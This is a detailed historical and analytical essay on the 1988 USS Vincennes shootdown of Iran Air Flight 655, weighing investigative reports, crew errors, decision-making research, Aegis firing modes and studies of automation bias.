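Other evidence about Rogers's temperament is weaker. An officer who had helped to run Navy wargames wrote to Carlson that Rogers had been a difficult student who broke the rules of engagement in the games, but he wrote in September 1989, when he already knew about the shootdown. RealClearHistory's *Iran Airliner Shootdown* (2018) describes Rogers as an officer who "longed to see action", which no tape or log can confirm. The ship's movements on the morning of the shootdown are better evidence.

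### The chase

The next table covers that morning up to take-off. The entries for 0411Z and 0540Z come from *Assumed Hostile* (Huynh 2003), a course paper that relies heavily on the Newsweek story. Most of the others come from Evans.

| Time (Z) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0411 | The frigate Montgomery reports explosions near a tanker, and headquarters in Bahrain sends Vincennes towards it |
| About 0420 | Vincennes launches its helicopter to look at the Iranian boats |
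| 0540 | The surface commander in Bahrain finds Vincennes about 40 miles north of where he thought he had told it to stay |
| About 0615 | Boats fire on the helicopter |
| About 0616 | Vincennes heads for the boats, which are at least seven miles away |
| 0639 | Rogers asks for permission to fire on boats he describes as closing |
| About 0640 | Vincennes and Montgomery enter Iranian territorial waters |
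| 0641 | The task force gives permission |
| 0642 | The boats turn towards Vincennes |
| 0643 | The American ships open fire |
| 0647 | Flight 655 takes off |

The surface commander, Captain Richard McKenna, believed he had told Rogers to send the helicopter north and keep the ship farther south, in case more boats came out from the island of Abu Musa. Admiral Crowe wrote in his endorsement that Vincennes had orders to go to the area and support Montgomery. Both may be right about different parts of the morning. According to Huynh, Bahrain ordered Vincennes back towards Abu Musa after 0540Z, and Rogers turned round but left the helicopter behind to watch the boats.

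The helicopter was not supposed to go within four miles of the boats. Its pilot admitted under oath that he had come within two or three miles, but denied it four years later in a letter to Newsweek. Carlson thought the boats' crews might have felt threatened and fired only warning shots.

Rogers told Evans that he went north to bring the helicopter back under the protection of his missiles. Evans replied that the helicopter could fly at three times the ship's speed, and that the missiles already covered it at 19 miles. Rogers told the Navy Times that he lost contact with the helicopter beyond 15 miles. The two reasons are compatible, but neither explains why he kept heading towards the boats once the helicopter was safe. Carlson said the other ships already knew it was safe.

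Evans put most weight on the minutes from 0639Z to 0643Z. The ship's data suggest that Vincennes was chasing boats that were heading for their own waters, although Rogers had described them as closing. They turned towards him a minute after he had permission to shoot. Nobody outside the Navy knew this until July 1992, when Crowe, by then retired, mentioned the time of the turn to the House Armed Services Committee. In 1988 he had described the turn before the permission, as if the turn had led to it.

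Crowe held Iran principally responsible on the premise that the Iranians had started the surface battle. They did fire first, if the shots at the helicopter count, but the cruiser then spent almost half an hour closing the distance. Rogers, however, held his fire until the boats had turned.

The bridge videotape is also evidence against a swarm attack. Vincennes passed one Iranian boat lying still in the water and another whose crew were relaxing on deck, and fired at neither. Iranian shells landed hundreds of yards short, 45 seconds after the cruiser's first rounds. In close-up film of the starboard bow, where Rogers had reported hits, Evans saw dents with the paint intact. But the tape runs only 38 minutes and the shooting went on until 0703Z, so the opening exchange may not be typical of the whole fight.

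Rogers asked for permission to fire, although the rules of engagement allowed him to fire at once on boats that threatened him. The request might show that he was a careful captain, but Carlson concluded that a captain with time to ask was not in danger. Rogers said that his training had taught him to "ask the boss". The request at least suggests that he had not yet seen a threat serious enough to fire on his own authority.

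### Iranian waters

Reagan administration officials said in 1988 that Vincennes was in international waters when it fired. Vice President George Bush told the United Nations on 14 July that the ship had acted in self-defence after going to help a neutral vessel. According to Huynh, the Pentagon had known from the ship's tapes since 10 July that Vincennes had been in Iranian waters, but had not told Bush.

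In December 1988, ICAO's investigators also placed the ship inside Iranian waters, using navigation data from American naval officers. Evans found no mention of the crossing in the public version of Fogarty's report. After Newsweek and ABC News covered the story in July 1992, the Pentagon acknowledged that the ship had been in Iranian waters for at least part of the incident (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Senator Sam Nunn called for an investigation.

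Rogers still denied the crossing. He told Evans, "At no time were we in Iranian territorial waters," and said on television that the dispute was "a problem of semantics". Three weeks later, on 21 July, Crowe told the House committee that the Aegis tapes definitely showed the crossing and that the Navy knew its time to the second.

Crowe defended the crossing as innocent passage, the right of a foreign ship to sail through another country's territorial waters without threatening it. Evans answered that Rogers "wasn't passing anywhere". Earlier on the morning of the crossing, an Omani officer had radioed Vincennes that manoeuvring at 30 knots was not innocent passage and asked the ship to leave Omani waters. Self-defence is the better argument, and it depends on whether the boats threatened Vincennes before Vincennes went after them.

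Crowe also told the committee that the ship's position played no part in the decision to fire, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). He was probably right legally, because a captain who believes a fighter is about to attack may defend his ship on either side of the 12-mile line. Crowe emphatically denied that Rogers had been the aggressor. Asked whether he found any fault with Rogers, he said he saw no "malperformance of a criminal nature", which left open whether Rogers had shown bad judgement.

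Newsweek's larger claims deserve more caution. IRE, an association of investigative journalists, summarised them as saying that the government had lied about the shootdown and fought a secret naval war against Iran. Crowe called the cover-up charges "patently false". He conceded that the military had carried out some secret operations but said that Congress had known of them. Time's *Sailing The Sea of Lies* reported that he had already refuted one of the secret-war claims, that American forces had secretly seized Iranian vessels. Newsweek was right that the ship was in Iranian waters, whether or not its claims about a secret war were true.

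### What the chase cost

Fogarty and the officers who endorsed his report wrote at length about the pressure of the last few minutes, but Evans complained that none of them had commented on the decisions that produced it. He wrote that Rogers had been at top speed for half an hour and that a slower approach would have allowed more time.

The gain in time would have been modest. A ship at 30 knots covers 15 miles in half an hour. If all of that distance brought Vincennes closer to Bandar Abbas, it took about two and a half minutes off the airliner's approach. Staying farther away would not have gained all of that time, because the radar would have picked up the aircraft later. Rogers would have had perhaps two minutes more than the three minutes and 40 seconds that Fogarty estimated.

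Staying out of the fight would have changed much more. The gun would not have jammed, the ship would not have turned hard at 30 knots, and the crew would have had no boats to connect with an approaching aircraft. The tactical action officer could also have watched the air picture. Carlson made a similar point when he asked, "Why do you want an Aegis cruiser out there shooting up boats?" The Navy had sent Vincennes to the Gulf mainly to counter the Silkworm, an Iranian anti-ship missile that could be fired from the shore, and Crowe called it probably the most serious threat there.

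Some of the responsibility lies with Rogers's superiors. Rear Admiral Less, who commanded the task force, allowed him to open fire on the boats. Less's flagship had no working data link that morning, so he relied largely on Rogers's report that the boats were closing. Huynh wrote that headquarters in Bahrain warned Vincennes by 0641Z that it had crossed the 12-mile line. If this secondhand claim is true, the task force knew where the ship was when it approved the shooting. Carlson suspected that the investigators had avoided the whole subject because blaming Rogers would have led to blaming Less, and then Crowe, who had already defended the shootdown in public.

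### One adviser with three jobs

The other decision, which Rogers made well before 3 July, was to rearrange his air-defence team for the Gulf. Golf Whiskey (GW) now advised him on the air threat, coordinated the ship's own air defence and talked to higher command by radio. The anti-air warfare coordinator (AAWC) kept his title but became largely a console operator.

The arrangement was attractive because it put one officer who knew the whole air picture beside the captain. But it left nobody whose main job was to supervise the petty officers between them and the captain. A strong AAWC could listen to a report, compare it with his own screen and correct it before it went further. GW now had that task along with two others, and on 3 July he was on the radio for much of the engagement.

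The AAWC could not easily make up for this. Huynh, again following Newsweek, wrote that the AAWC had stood the watch only twice before. In *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* (1990), Gene Rochlin, a Berkeley scholar who studied high-risk organisations, agreed with Fogarty that the more junior tactical information coordinator (TIC) had taken the lead.

The false report of a descent therefore went straight from the TIC to the captain's headset, and nobody checked it. Lieutenant William Montford, who had warned Rogers that the aircraft might be an airliner, was standing right behind him and later testified that he never saw any sign of a descent. Nobody was responsible for noticing that Montford and the TIC disagreed.

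Fogarty's recommendations for the AAWC and GW would have undone much of the arrangement. Crowe went a little further in the U.S. Department of Defense report, calling for a formal procedure for designating targets whenever a ship was operating among airliners and for better discipline on the voice circuits. He still thought Rogers and his senior officers had acted reasonably, because a watch team has to work as a unit and cannot double-check every piece of data in a battle. That is a fair defence of the men, who worked within the arrangement they had, but a weaker defence of the arrangement itself, which left the most important reports as unchecked as the trivial ones.

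The old arrangement might not have caught the error, since a stronger AAWC might have believed the aircraft was an F-14 as firmly as GW did. But his console would have shown the correct altitude, and he would have been responsible for checking it.

### Rochlin: control and management

Rochlin thought the problem went deeper than where the crew sat on one ship. He borrowed a distinction between control and management from the political scientist Martin Landau. An organisation can control events if it has correct information and a model that covers every case, because it can then compare what is happening with what should be happening and correct the difference. When people know that their information is incomplete, they manage instead, working with a rough picture and revising it as they go.

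He argued that Aegis crews had been trained for control. The crew of Vincennes was ready to activate an elaborate system against a clear enemy, and the only uncertainty they expected was deliberate deception. A civil aircraft that was late, silent and heading for a gun battle did not fit those expectations. They had neither the time nor the training to consider other explanations for it, so they kept the one they had.

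Rochlin had also watched combat centers aboard American aircraft carriers during exercises. There the tactical action officer pulls together reports from several teams and forms his own picture of the battle. Rochlin judged from the investigation's proceedings that the missile system had become central aboard Vincennes. The tactical action officer merely fed information into the process, and the captain, who decided whether to let the system fire, had become "an authority rather than an expert".

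He was impatient with stress as an explanation. Stress is normal in battle, he wrote, and a ship that cannot work properly under it has failed as a weapon, however well its electronics perform. He also thought the Navy's tradition of holding the captain responsible for everything had narrowed the inquiry, so that Fogarty's board asked whether Rogers was justified in firing, given the information he had, instead of why that information was so wrong.

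His account fits the watch team well, but it interprets Fogarty's evidence and adds little new evidence about Vincennes. Rochlin also mistakenly put the airliner's delay at 18 minutes instead of 27 and described the AAWC, rather than GW, as the captain's adviser in the decision to fire. His main comparison was with Sides, which had simpler equipment and judged the aircraft no threat. But Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying at it, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of Aegis from the effect of the fight.

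### Dotterway: missing feedback

Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain, set out in her June 1992 Naval Postgraduate School thesis to show that stress had mattered less than Fogarty thought. She worked from the public version of his report, the transcript of a Senate hearing and her own interviews with Rogers. She first did a statistical analysis, which she took as support for Rogers's theory that the crew confused two aircraft. She then applied three models to the events to look for causes.

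The first model treated the events as a single chain in which each one changed the setting for the next. The second divided the ship into parts such as task, structure, people, technology and culture, and was used to examine how a change in one affected the others. The third came from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and was used to find feedback loops. A negative loop corrects a departure from the right course, as when a thermostat turns off the heating, while a positive loop makes the departure larger.

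The crew's belief that the aircraft was an F-14 shows the difference between positive and negative feedback. Once someone had labelled it an F-14 on the large screen, the radio operator began to address it as a fighter. It did not answer, which made the label look right, and this was positive feedback. Negative feedback would have been an officer reading the altitude on his console and telling the others on the net that the aircraft was climbing.

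Dotterway found many causes and thought the most significant was the crew's failure to tell two aircraft apart, which she attributed mainly to the lack of negative feedback. The claim about the two aircraft is doubtful. Besides the difficulties with the reported descent, Evans pointed out that Rogers had announced his intention to fire before the aircraft reached 20 miles, the point at which, by his own account, the second track appeared. The second aircraft could not have prompted that announcement, though it might have strengthened his belief later.

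The point about feedback holds up better because it does not depend on a second aircraft, and it applies equally to a petty officer who misread his screen and to one who saw what he expected. It also matches what Fogarty and Crowe wanted to fix in the watch team. However, her models could only arrange evidence that others had collected, and her one new witness was the captain whose theory she was testing. She wrote that the thesis was meant to develop ways of studying such accidents, not to find out the truth. Her claim that stress mattered less than Fogarty thought is weaker still, since it relies largely on the second aircraft to explain the errors.

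## Where the explanations part, and the evidence that tests them

Most of the evidence fits more than one of the four explanations. The petty officer who reported a false descent was hurried, poorly supervised, sure he was watching an F-14 and reading numbers off a small screen, and nobody can say how much each contributed. It is easier to test the explanations by asking what would have happened if one thing had been different. They disagree about whether Captain Rogers would have fired without the crew's two worst errors, whether he needed more time, and whether better screens or training would help the next crew.

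### Would Rogers have fired without the two errors?

Admiral Crowe, General Crist and Rear Admiral Fogarty had the same tapes and testimony but disagreed about which errors mattered. In his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense report, Crowe concluded that neither the Mode II reply nor the reported descent had decided the outcome. He then listed "6 significant problems" (the list has seven entries) that Rogers could neither control nor discount. The list repeats the circumstances he cited in Rogers's defence, such as the gun battle and the unanswered warnings, and adds that the aircraft emitted no radar signals that would identify it. All seven problems would have existed even if the crew had made no mistakes.

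Crowe counted the missing radar signals among the reasons for firing, but they were the reason Rogers had waited at 20 miles.

Fogarty gave a longer list, of sixteen grounds on which he thought Rogers had mainly based his decision. This is how they look when checked against the tapes:

| How the ground holds up | Grounds |
|---|---|
| Sound, or nearly so (10) | Take-off from a joint airfield towards the ship; closing on a steady bearing; low and off the airway's centreline; silence on the radio; no friendly aircraft near enough to look; Iranian fighters flying during the April battle; the holiday warning; the P-3 patrol plane; the Stark attack; the chance of a suicide attack |
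| Relevant only if the aircraft was an F-14 (2) | F-14s can attack without emitting; F-14s can carry missiles, bombs and rockets |
| Wrong (4) | The Mode II reply; a turn towards USS Montgomery; manoeuvring into an attack position; falling altitude, which Fogarty listed together with rising speed and closing range |

Ten of the sixteen survive, but they support Crowe less than they seem to. They gave Rogers reason to be on guard but did little to help him tell a fighter from an airliner. Several, such as the Stark attack and the holiday warning, would have been true even if no aircraft had taken off. Most of the rest would have been true of any airliner that left Bandar Abbas late that morning and did not answer its radio. The Mode II reply and the descent did bear on whether the aircraft was a fighter, because airliners do not send Mode II and rarely descend six minutes after take-off.

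Even the airliner's bearing was only roughly steady. A contact that approaches on a constant bearing is on course to hit the ship. The airliner bore 25 degrees from Vincennes until it was 34 miles away, but 18 degrees at 16 miles and 10 degrees when the cruiser fired its missiles. Some of that change came from the cruiser's own movement, but the readings still put the airliner's closest approach at about three and a half miles. A fighter with Maverick missiles did not need to fly over the ship, so the change in bearing would not have ruled out an attack, but it was one more sign against one.

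Some invented figures show how Crowe and Crist could disagree about the same evidence. Suppose the accurate evidence left Rogers with even odds that the aircraft was a fighter. Suppose also that a Mode II reply was 20 times as likely to come from a fighter as from an airliner, and a descent five times as likely. The mistaken reports of both would then raise the odds to 100 to 1. A captain willing to fire at even odds would fire with or without these errors, which is in effect Crowe's position, but one who wanted to be 90% sure would fire only because of them.

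Crist thought the errors influenced Rogers's decision to fire. He wrote that the falling altitude, rising speed and closing course were the most important things Rogers had been told. Rogers testified that altitude was one piece of information among many, but his memory of why he fired is weak evidence, because he had strong reason to believe afterwards that he would have been right to fire even without the errors.

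Fogarty's opinion that Rogers might not have fired on the computers' information alone depends on whether that information includes the crew's "F-14" label. The sensors had detected a climbing aircraft that sent only Mode III, but the crew had entered it in the computers as an F-14. When Crist approved the findings, he wrote that this entry had formed a "positive, authoritative identification", whatever the ship's signals team had or had not reported. A captain who trusted only the large screens would therefore have seen the aircraft labeled as an F-14, with nothing to show that it was climbing.

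The best evidence for testing the explanations is what Rogers did between 0652Z and 0654Z. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, he knew that it had been reported as an F-14, had not answered warnings and was closing, but he did not fire. He fired a little over a minute later. The aircraft was still emitting no radar signals, so the reason for doubt that had stopped him still held. But it was now much closer, Golf Whiskey (GW) had reported it turning to attack, and the tactical information coordinator (TIC) had begun to call out falling altitudes. Crowe would say the range decided it and Crist would say the reports did. Because the range and the reports changed together, we can't tell from the record which was decisive.

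The F-14 label probably mattered more than the descent. Before anybody reported a descent to him, Rogers told the task force that the aircraft was an F-14 and that he meant to fire. The task force commander agreed because Vincennes had identified the aircraft as an F-14, it was flying towards the ship, and Rogers would warn it first. The label also gave the crew an explanation for the missing signals. Without it, Rogers would have faced an "unknown assumed enemy". He might still have fired at ten miles, but that is far from certain, because he had already held off once over a missing signal.

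An experiment could come closer to an answer by putting experienced captains through the same seven minutes in a simulator, some with the F-14 report and some without, some with the false descent and some without, and counting how many fired. If 90 per cent fired with the F-14 report and 60 per cent without it, the experimenters would need about 64 captains, by a standard calculation, to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. Each captain could take part only once and must not recognise the case, which would be hard to ensure because the shootdown is so well known in the Navy.

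### What USS Sides saw

USS Sides is the only other ship that can help show whether Rogers lacked time or his crew used it badly. It picked up the airliner on radar at about 0648Z, when the plane was 32 miles away and at 1,500 feet. For the next six minutes, the crews of Sides and Vincennes tracked the same aircraft. The frigate Montgomery, about five miles from Vincennes and in the same fight, never picked up the airliner on radar. Neither did the E-2C warning aircraft that took off from the carrier Forrestal as Flight 655 was leaving the runway.

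Sides at first treated the aircraft as a possible threat. Its tactical action officer ordered a fire-control radar to lock on, although the aircraft was crossing rather than approaching, and the ship reported over the data link that its weapons were on the target. After Vincennes reported an F-14, one operator on Sides questioned the aircraft electronically and read an altitude of 7,000 feet and a Mode III code. He later said he had judged it to be a "Haj" flight, a name taken from the pilgrimage to Mecca that ships' crews in the Gulf often used for the regular service that flew as Flight 655. A second man remembered the same judgement and said they had told the tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. A third described growing excitement and yelling in the combat information center (CIC) about a commercial aircraft.

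Commander Carlson, the captain of Sides, who later criticised Rogers in print, judged the aircraft no threat. The reasons he gave were how far away it would pass, an F-14's limited ability to attack a ship, the lack of radar signals, and precedent. He then noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to the Iranian P-3.

Carlson allowed for the possibility that the aircraft was an F-14, and his second reason was that even an F-14 on that course was unlikely to hurt his ship. This is therefore not evidence that a calmer captain had recognised an airliner, because he did not need to recognise one to reach that judgement.

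According to the positions in the record, the airliner's path came no closer than about 15 to 18 miles to Sides, outside the 13-mile range of a Maverick. At the same point in the flight, Rogers expected the aircraft to come within range of his ship in seconds. A mistake by Carlson about the aircraft would probably not have harmed Sides, but Rogers might have lost men if he wrongly held his fire. Carlson also had no gun battle to distract him. We can therefore learn very little from comparing the two captains about whether Rogers had enough time to decide.

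We learn more from it about reading a screen, because reading an altitude takes no longer when the aircraft is flying toward the person reading it. Fogarty had no data tapes from Sides, so the next table compares what the Sides crew remembered with what Vincennes recorded. Fogarty had to estimate when some of the remembered events happened.

| Time (Z) | Man on Sides | What he remembered | What Vincennes recorded |
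|---|---|---|---|
| 0648 | Tactical action officer | About 10,000 feet, 400 knots | 2,500 feet, 232 knots |
| 0648 | Weapons console operator | 3,500 feet, 480 knots | 2,500 feet, 232 knots |
| 0650 | The same operator | Climbing to 5,000 feet | 6,160 feet |
| 0651 | Operator who questioned the aircraft | 7,000 feet | 7,000 feet |
| 0651 | Standby tracker | Climbing to 9,000 or 10,000 feet | 7,000 to 8,500 feet |
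| 0653 | Captain | 11,000 feet | 11,230 feet |

These men were not under attack, and some were still badly wrong. The tactical action officer was off by 7,500 feet, if Fogarty matched his recollection to the right minute. He also said he first became aware of the aircraft when Vincennes reported an F-14, but the data link had carried his ship's message about weapons on the target nearly three minutes earlier. These errors are a reason to be cautious about relying on any single remembered figure from Vincennes.

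But no one on Sides is recorded as remembering the aircraft descending. Their errors also differed. The transponder code was 6760; two men remembered only that it was in the 6700s, one said 6710 and another said 6707. Several men on Vincennes, by contrast, remembered the same wrong code. This favours the second explanation, that belief spread through the CIC, over the idea that time pressure alone made everyone misread the data.

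The Sides crew gave their statements after learning that an airliner had been destroyed, and people who know an outcome tend to remember having foreseen it. Those who remembered saying "Haj" may have said it with much less confidence than they later recalled. But the Vincennes crew also knew, and they still described a descent. Each crew also had an interest in its own version.

Sides also had trouble passing on information, much as Vincennes did with Lieutenant Montford's warning. Fogarty's timeline contains no message from Sides telling Vincennes or the task force that the aircraft might be an airliner. The surface commander had just put Sides under Rogers's control, so the two ships were talking to each other, and Vincennes was announcing on a shared radio net that it would shoot. Sides had more than two minutes to get its correct reading to Rogers, but the reading did not reach him. The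 frigate's only recorded contribution was a warning to the airliner at 0653Z.

I would put more weight on how the crews used their time than on how much they had, at least for the altitude and the code. I wouldn't extend this to the decision to fire, because nobody in the record faced the same choice as Rogers without also having his problems.

Better records from the frigate Sides might have settled part of this. Fogarty's exhibits include a tape from the ship's voice recorder, but it may lack the relevant conversations. The same type of recorder in Vincennes captured radio nets and several command circuits, but not the internal net that carried the false reports. If the Sides tape does include those conversations, it would show whether anyone said "Haj" before Vincennes fired, and how firmly. Separating the effect of available time from the effect of how crews use it would require a simulator.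 Experimenters could run the same flight with and without a gun battle, and with the aircraft either approaching or crossing, and record who reads the altitude correctly as well as who fires.

### What Vincennes had trained for

The Navy could change its screens and its training, but not the geography of the Gulf. Fogarty judged the ship adequately trained, and on paper it was, but it had left for the Gulf at short notice and missed two exercises that ships normally completed before joining the Middle East Force.

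The training the Vincennes did get on the way was demanding. On 9 May, off the Philippines, 17 American aircraft made a mock attack on the ship. The crew had to pick them out from many other aircraft, including routine flights near Clark Air Base. But they did so mainly with Mode IV, the encrypted allied code, which Iranian fighters and airliners do not send.

Fogarty wrote that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly aircraft from unknown ones mainly for use in the open ocean, and that its weapons often reacted faster than its sensors could evaluate a contact. Among other changes to training, he asked for common identification criteria for seas where both warplanes and airliners fly.

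### The experiments

Congress paid for a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Roberts complains that it began from an unproven diagnosis of stress, but its experiments still have some value because they tested what crews did, not what had happened in 1988. Their results come chiefly from Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), whose paper *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* describes a new display and its first trial, but misdates the shootdown to 1986.

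The programme began with research on how officers in a CIC make decisions. Morrison and colleagues summarise Kaempf, Wolf and Miller's analysis of how captains and tactical action officers used information. In 87 per cent of cases where the officers were working out what was happening, they matched what they saw to something they had met before. In 12 per cent they built a new story to explain it. They chose 94 per cent of their actions by recognising which established tactic applied under the rules of engagement.

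These percentages describe how officers think but don't show how often they are right. They fit Klein's reading of the shootdown and make Crowe's view of the F-14 label harder to accept. If officers mostly recognise a type of threat and then apply the matching tactic, a wrong label has a large effect on what they do. Crowe could reply that "unknown assumed enemy" is also a type, with its own tactic.

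The researchers then watched experienced teams handle simulated coastal missions with the Navy's existing displays. The teams mixed up track numbers, such as recalling 7003 as 7033. They confused ascending aircraft with descending ones and closing aircraft with departing ones, and they attached past events to the wrong track. Some kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of later information, and some judged a track by old intelligence or by other, similar tracks.

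These are nearly the same errors made aboard the Vincennes, but the crews who made them were in no danger. They show that people can confuse a climb with a descent even without a second aircraft's data on the screen, so there is less need for the track-number theory to explain the reported descent. But Morrison and colleagues knew the Vincennes story and were looking for errors of this kind. They also give no rates and do not say whether crews were more likely to remember a suspected attacker as descending, which would bear directly on scenario fulfillment.

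### The trial of a new display

The prototype display arranged data the ship already had so that the captain had less to remember. Its designers chose to support the captain's judgement rather than automate it. One panel plotted each aircraft's altitude against its range and showed its past path. On that panel, Flight 655 would have appeared as a line rising from 900 feet at 47 miles to nearly 13,000 feet at 10 miles. Another panel showed which planned responses were due and which the crew had already carried out. A third, called the basis for assessment, listed the evidence for and against treating a track as a threat, along with the assumptions a captain had to accept. The designers meant this panel to stop people from clinging to their first idea.

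Eight teams of experienced officers, each built around a captain and a tactical action officer, ran simulated peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous aircraft in a mock CIC in San Diego. Each team ran four scenarios, two with the prototype beside its usual displays and two without it, for a total of 32 runs. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition.

| Measure | Result with the prototype |
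|---|---|
| Naming the most important contacts, early and midway | Better, and statistically significant |
| Naming them late in the scenario | No real difference |
| Timely defensive action against imminent threats | More likely, and statistically significant |
| Warning contacts or illuminating them with radar | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Fewer, and statistically significant |
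| Share of talk devoted to the important contacts | Slightly higher, but not significant |

The officers rated it 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness, and observers who checked once a minute found them looking at it in 66 per cent of the checks.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests. For the drop in spoken exchanges, the researchers report a t value of 2.16 with 15 degrees of freedom, just above the usual two-sided threshold of 2.13. Fifteen degrees of freedom imply sixteen paired comparisons, probably two from each of the eight teams, and two results from the same team are not fully independent. Counting each team once would have given seven degrees of freedom and a threshold of 2.36, although the t value would also have changed. The researchers were also testing their own design, and the officers always knew when they were using it.

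A bigger gap is that the results include no count of neutral aircraft that the teams wrongly engaged, the error that started the programme. The officers thought the "basis for assessment" panel would help prevent such mistakes, but they gave that opinion after the test. The panel was not among those they used most, and they valued it chiefly for conflicting data when a captain had time to study it. Rogers had conflicting data but almost no time to study it. The gain in defensive action is also ambiguous evidence on this point, because the crew of Vincennes thought it was acting in defence.

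### Training, and the trial nobody has run

The evidence on team training is more mixed. In one experiment, training significantly changed how well teams performed under test conditions, but the experimenters found no conclusive evidence that the level of stress they created made any difference. That result fits poorly with a programme founded on the idea that stress matters, though a simulator may not frighten people enough, since nobody in it expects to die.

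The programme's last phase was to bring together its work on displays and training. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith set out plans to study the two jointly and draw up guidelines for combining them. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe a self-paced training system for a Navy with smaller crews and budgets, with content based on the programme's findings.

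McCarthy and his co-authors trace the programme to both Stark, whose crew failed to fire at an attacker, and Vincennes, whose crew fired at an airliner. A display or training course that made captains more reluctant to shoot would prevent some disasters like Vincennes but cause more like Stark. A trial therefore has to count both airliners shot down and attackers let through, and a real improvement would lower one without raising the other.

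Such a trial would need many runs if wrong shots were rare. If teams fired on an airliner in one run out of twenty, the 32 runs in San Diego would have produced only one or two cases. Showing that a new display had halved that rate would take roughly 900 runs with it and 900 without. Researchers could reduce the number by writing scenarios so ambiguous that experienced crews often get them wrong, as the crew of Vincennes did.

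## Whether another Aegis mode would have changed the outcome

In Manual, Semi-Auto and Auto SM, no missile launches until a person acts. Captain Rogers would have faced the same decision in any of these modes, with the same false reports, and he would very probably have decided the same way. Using a different one of the three could have changed the launch time only by seconds.

The missiles launched 17 seconds after Rogers turned the firing key. If a fully manual shot had taken 45 seconds, the airliner would have been about seven miles away at launch instead of ten, and nobody in the combat information center (CIC) would have known any more about it. A mode that needed five seconds would have let Rogers wait another 12 seconds, during which the airliner flew little more than a mile. He had already waited a minute and a quarter after the aircraft passed 20 miles, and nobody corrected the altitude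 reports while he waited.

### What a rule would have done

In Auto-Special, the computer would have fired at any track that met conditions Rogers had approved beforehand. The Navy does not publish its weapons rules, so this table applies invented ones to the values recorded on the ship's tapes.

| Invented rule: fire at a closing track that is... | What Aegis held on Flight 655 | Result |
|---|---|---|
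| Below 100 feet and faster than 500 knots | Never below 900 feet, never above 385 knots before launch | No shot |
| Above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots | Never above 13,000 feet before launch | No shot |
| Inside 20 miles and sending Mode II | Mode III only, code 6760 | No shot |
| Inside 20 miles and losing height | Climbing throughout | No shot |
| Inside 20 miles and faster than 350 knots | 360 knots at 20 miles | Fires at about 0652:45Z |
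| Inside 20 miles and marked as an assumed enemy | Marked "unknown assumed enemy" by an operator | Fires at about 0652:45Z |

A captain worried about F-14s might well have chosen something like the speed rule, since Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400 knots. But the U.S. Department of Defense report gives the normal climbing speed of an Airbus as 350 to 370 knots and its cruising speed as 450 to 460, so no speed limit could have included the fighters and excluded the airliners.

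Under the rule based on the label, the system would have fired about a minute and a half before Rogers did. At the average speed of the missiles actually fired, the first one would have reached the airliner roughly 16 miles from the ship, about where the airliner was when USS Sides made the only radio call that included the airliner's transponder code.

A rule based only on range and label would not have delayed firing over the missing radar signals, as Rogers did. Because the standing order gave every track from Iran the label that met the rule's condition, the rule would also have covered all ten civil flights scheduled from Bandar Abbas that day if they had flown towards the ship, unless an operator changed the label first. Whoever wrote the order to cover all tracks from Iran would therefore have largely decided which aircraft the ship shot at, without having seen the tracks.

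It is unclear how the computer would have interpreted the label. The crew's identification rule used "assumed enemy", but the operator labeled Flight 655 "unknown assumed enemy". If the computer treated these as different categories, a rule written for "assumed enemy" would not have applied to the airliner.

If the crew had kept the firing key at red until Rogers decided to fire, as Captain Galluch's crew did at Dahlgren, no rule could have launched a missile before 0654:05Z. The computer would then have fired within seconds of the key being turned, slightly earlier than the actual launch. But a captain who was in a gun battle and expecting an air attack might have left the key at green.

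The table is based on the assumption that a rule works as written. The alert rules in use that day produced no alert for Flight 655, and the Department did not explain why, so a weapons rule might also not have worked as its author expected.

Four of the six rules would have spared the airliner, because the computers' record of the track did not contain the crew's two worst errors. But a rule strict enough to spare Flight 655 would also have spared an attacker that flew like an airliner, the danger Admiral Crowe stressed.

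### Did the crew trust the computer or reject it?

Singer, in *Wired for War*, treated the shootdown as a case of people trusting a computer too much, a reading that is still common. Wills, a former naval officer, told the American Homefront Project (2025) that the men at the displays thought they saw a descending F-14, and that what appears on a screen "can sometimes be deceptive".

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, came close to the opposite view. They wrote that Aegis had "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of its own wrong judgment. They used the case to illustrate algorithm aversion, the habit of rejecting a machine's sound advice. The reverse habit, relying on a machine too much, is automation bias.

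The tapes do not support either account as it stands. Kahn and her co-authors are wrong about what the computer produced. Aegis held a climbing track with a Mode III code but, as Crowe had pointed out, it could not identify aircraft types. People had entered the only identities attached to the track, "unknown assumed enemy" and "F-14". Kahn and her co-authors took their claim from a 2024 report, on which Kahn was also the lead author, rather than from the investigation.

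The ship held accurate data that should have made the crew doubt itself, but crew members could not have rejected data they had not seen. Golf Whiskey (GW), the captain's adviser on the air threat, never checked the altitude on his own console, and nobody knows what the tactical information coordinator saw on his.

Singer's reading has the opposite problem, because the computer had made no recommendation and GW had trusted people. Two details do support Singer. The identification supervisor relied on a readout that was still set to search the airfield, and the large screen showed the crew's own "F-14" label among the radar data. If the crew trusted a machine too much, it was mainly by trusting a label they had assigned themselves.

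### The experiment at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin mentioned Vincennes only in passing while reporting an experiment on how far people follow advice from a machine. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy judged whether pictures of aircraft showed their own side's planes or an enemy's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had seven or ten seconds for each picture, and some pictures hid part of the aircraft. After a cadet answered, the experimenters usually offered a second opinion, attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst and described as either well tested or still in testing. Whether the opinion was right varied at random, and the cadet could then change his or her answer.

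The experimenters compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had used for the same task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public sample 9%, counting all rounds, including those in which the AI was right. Among only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

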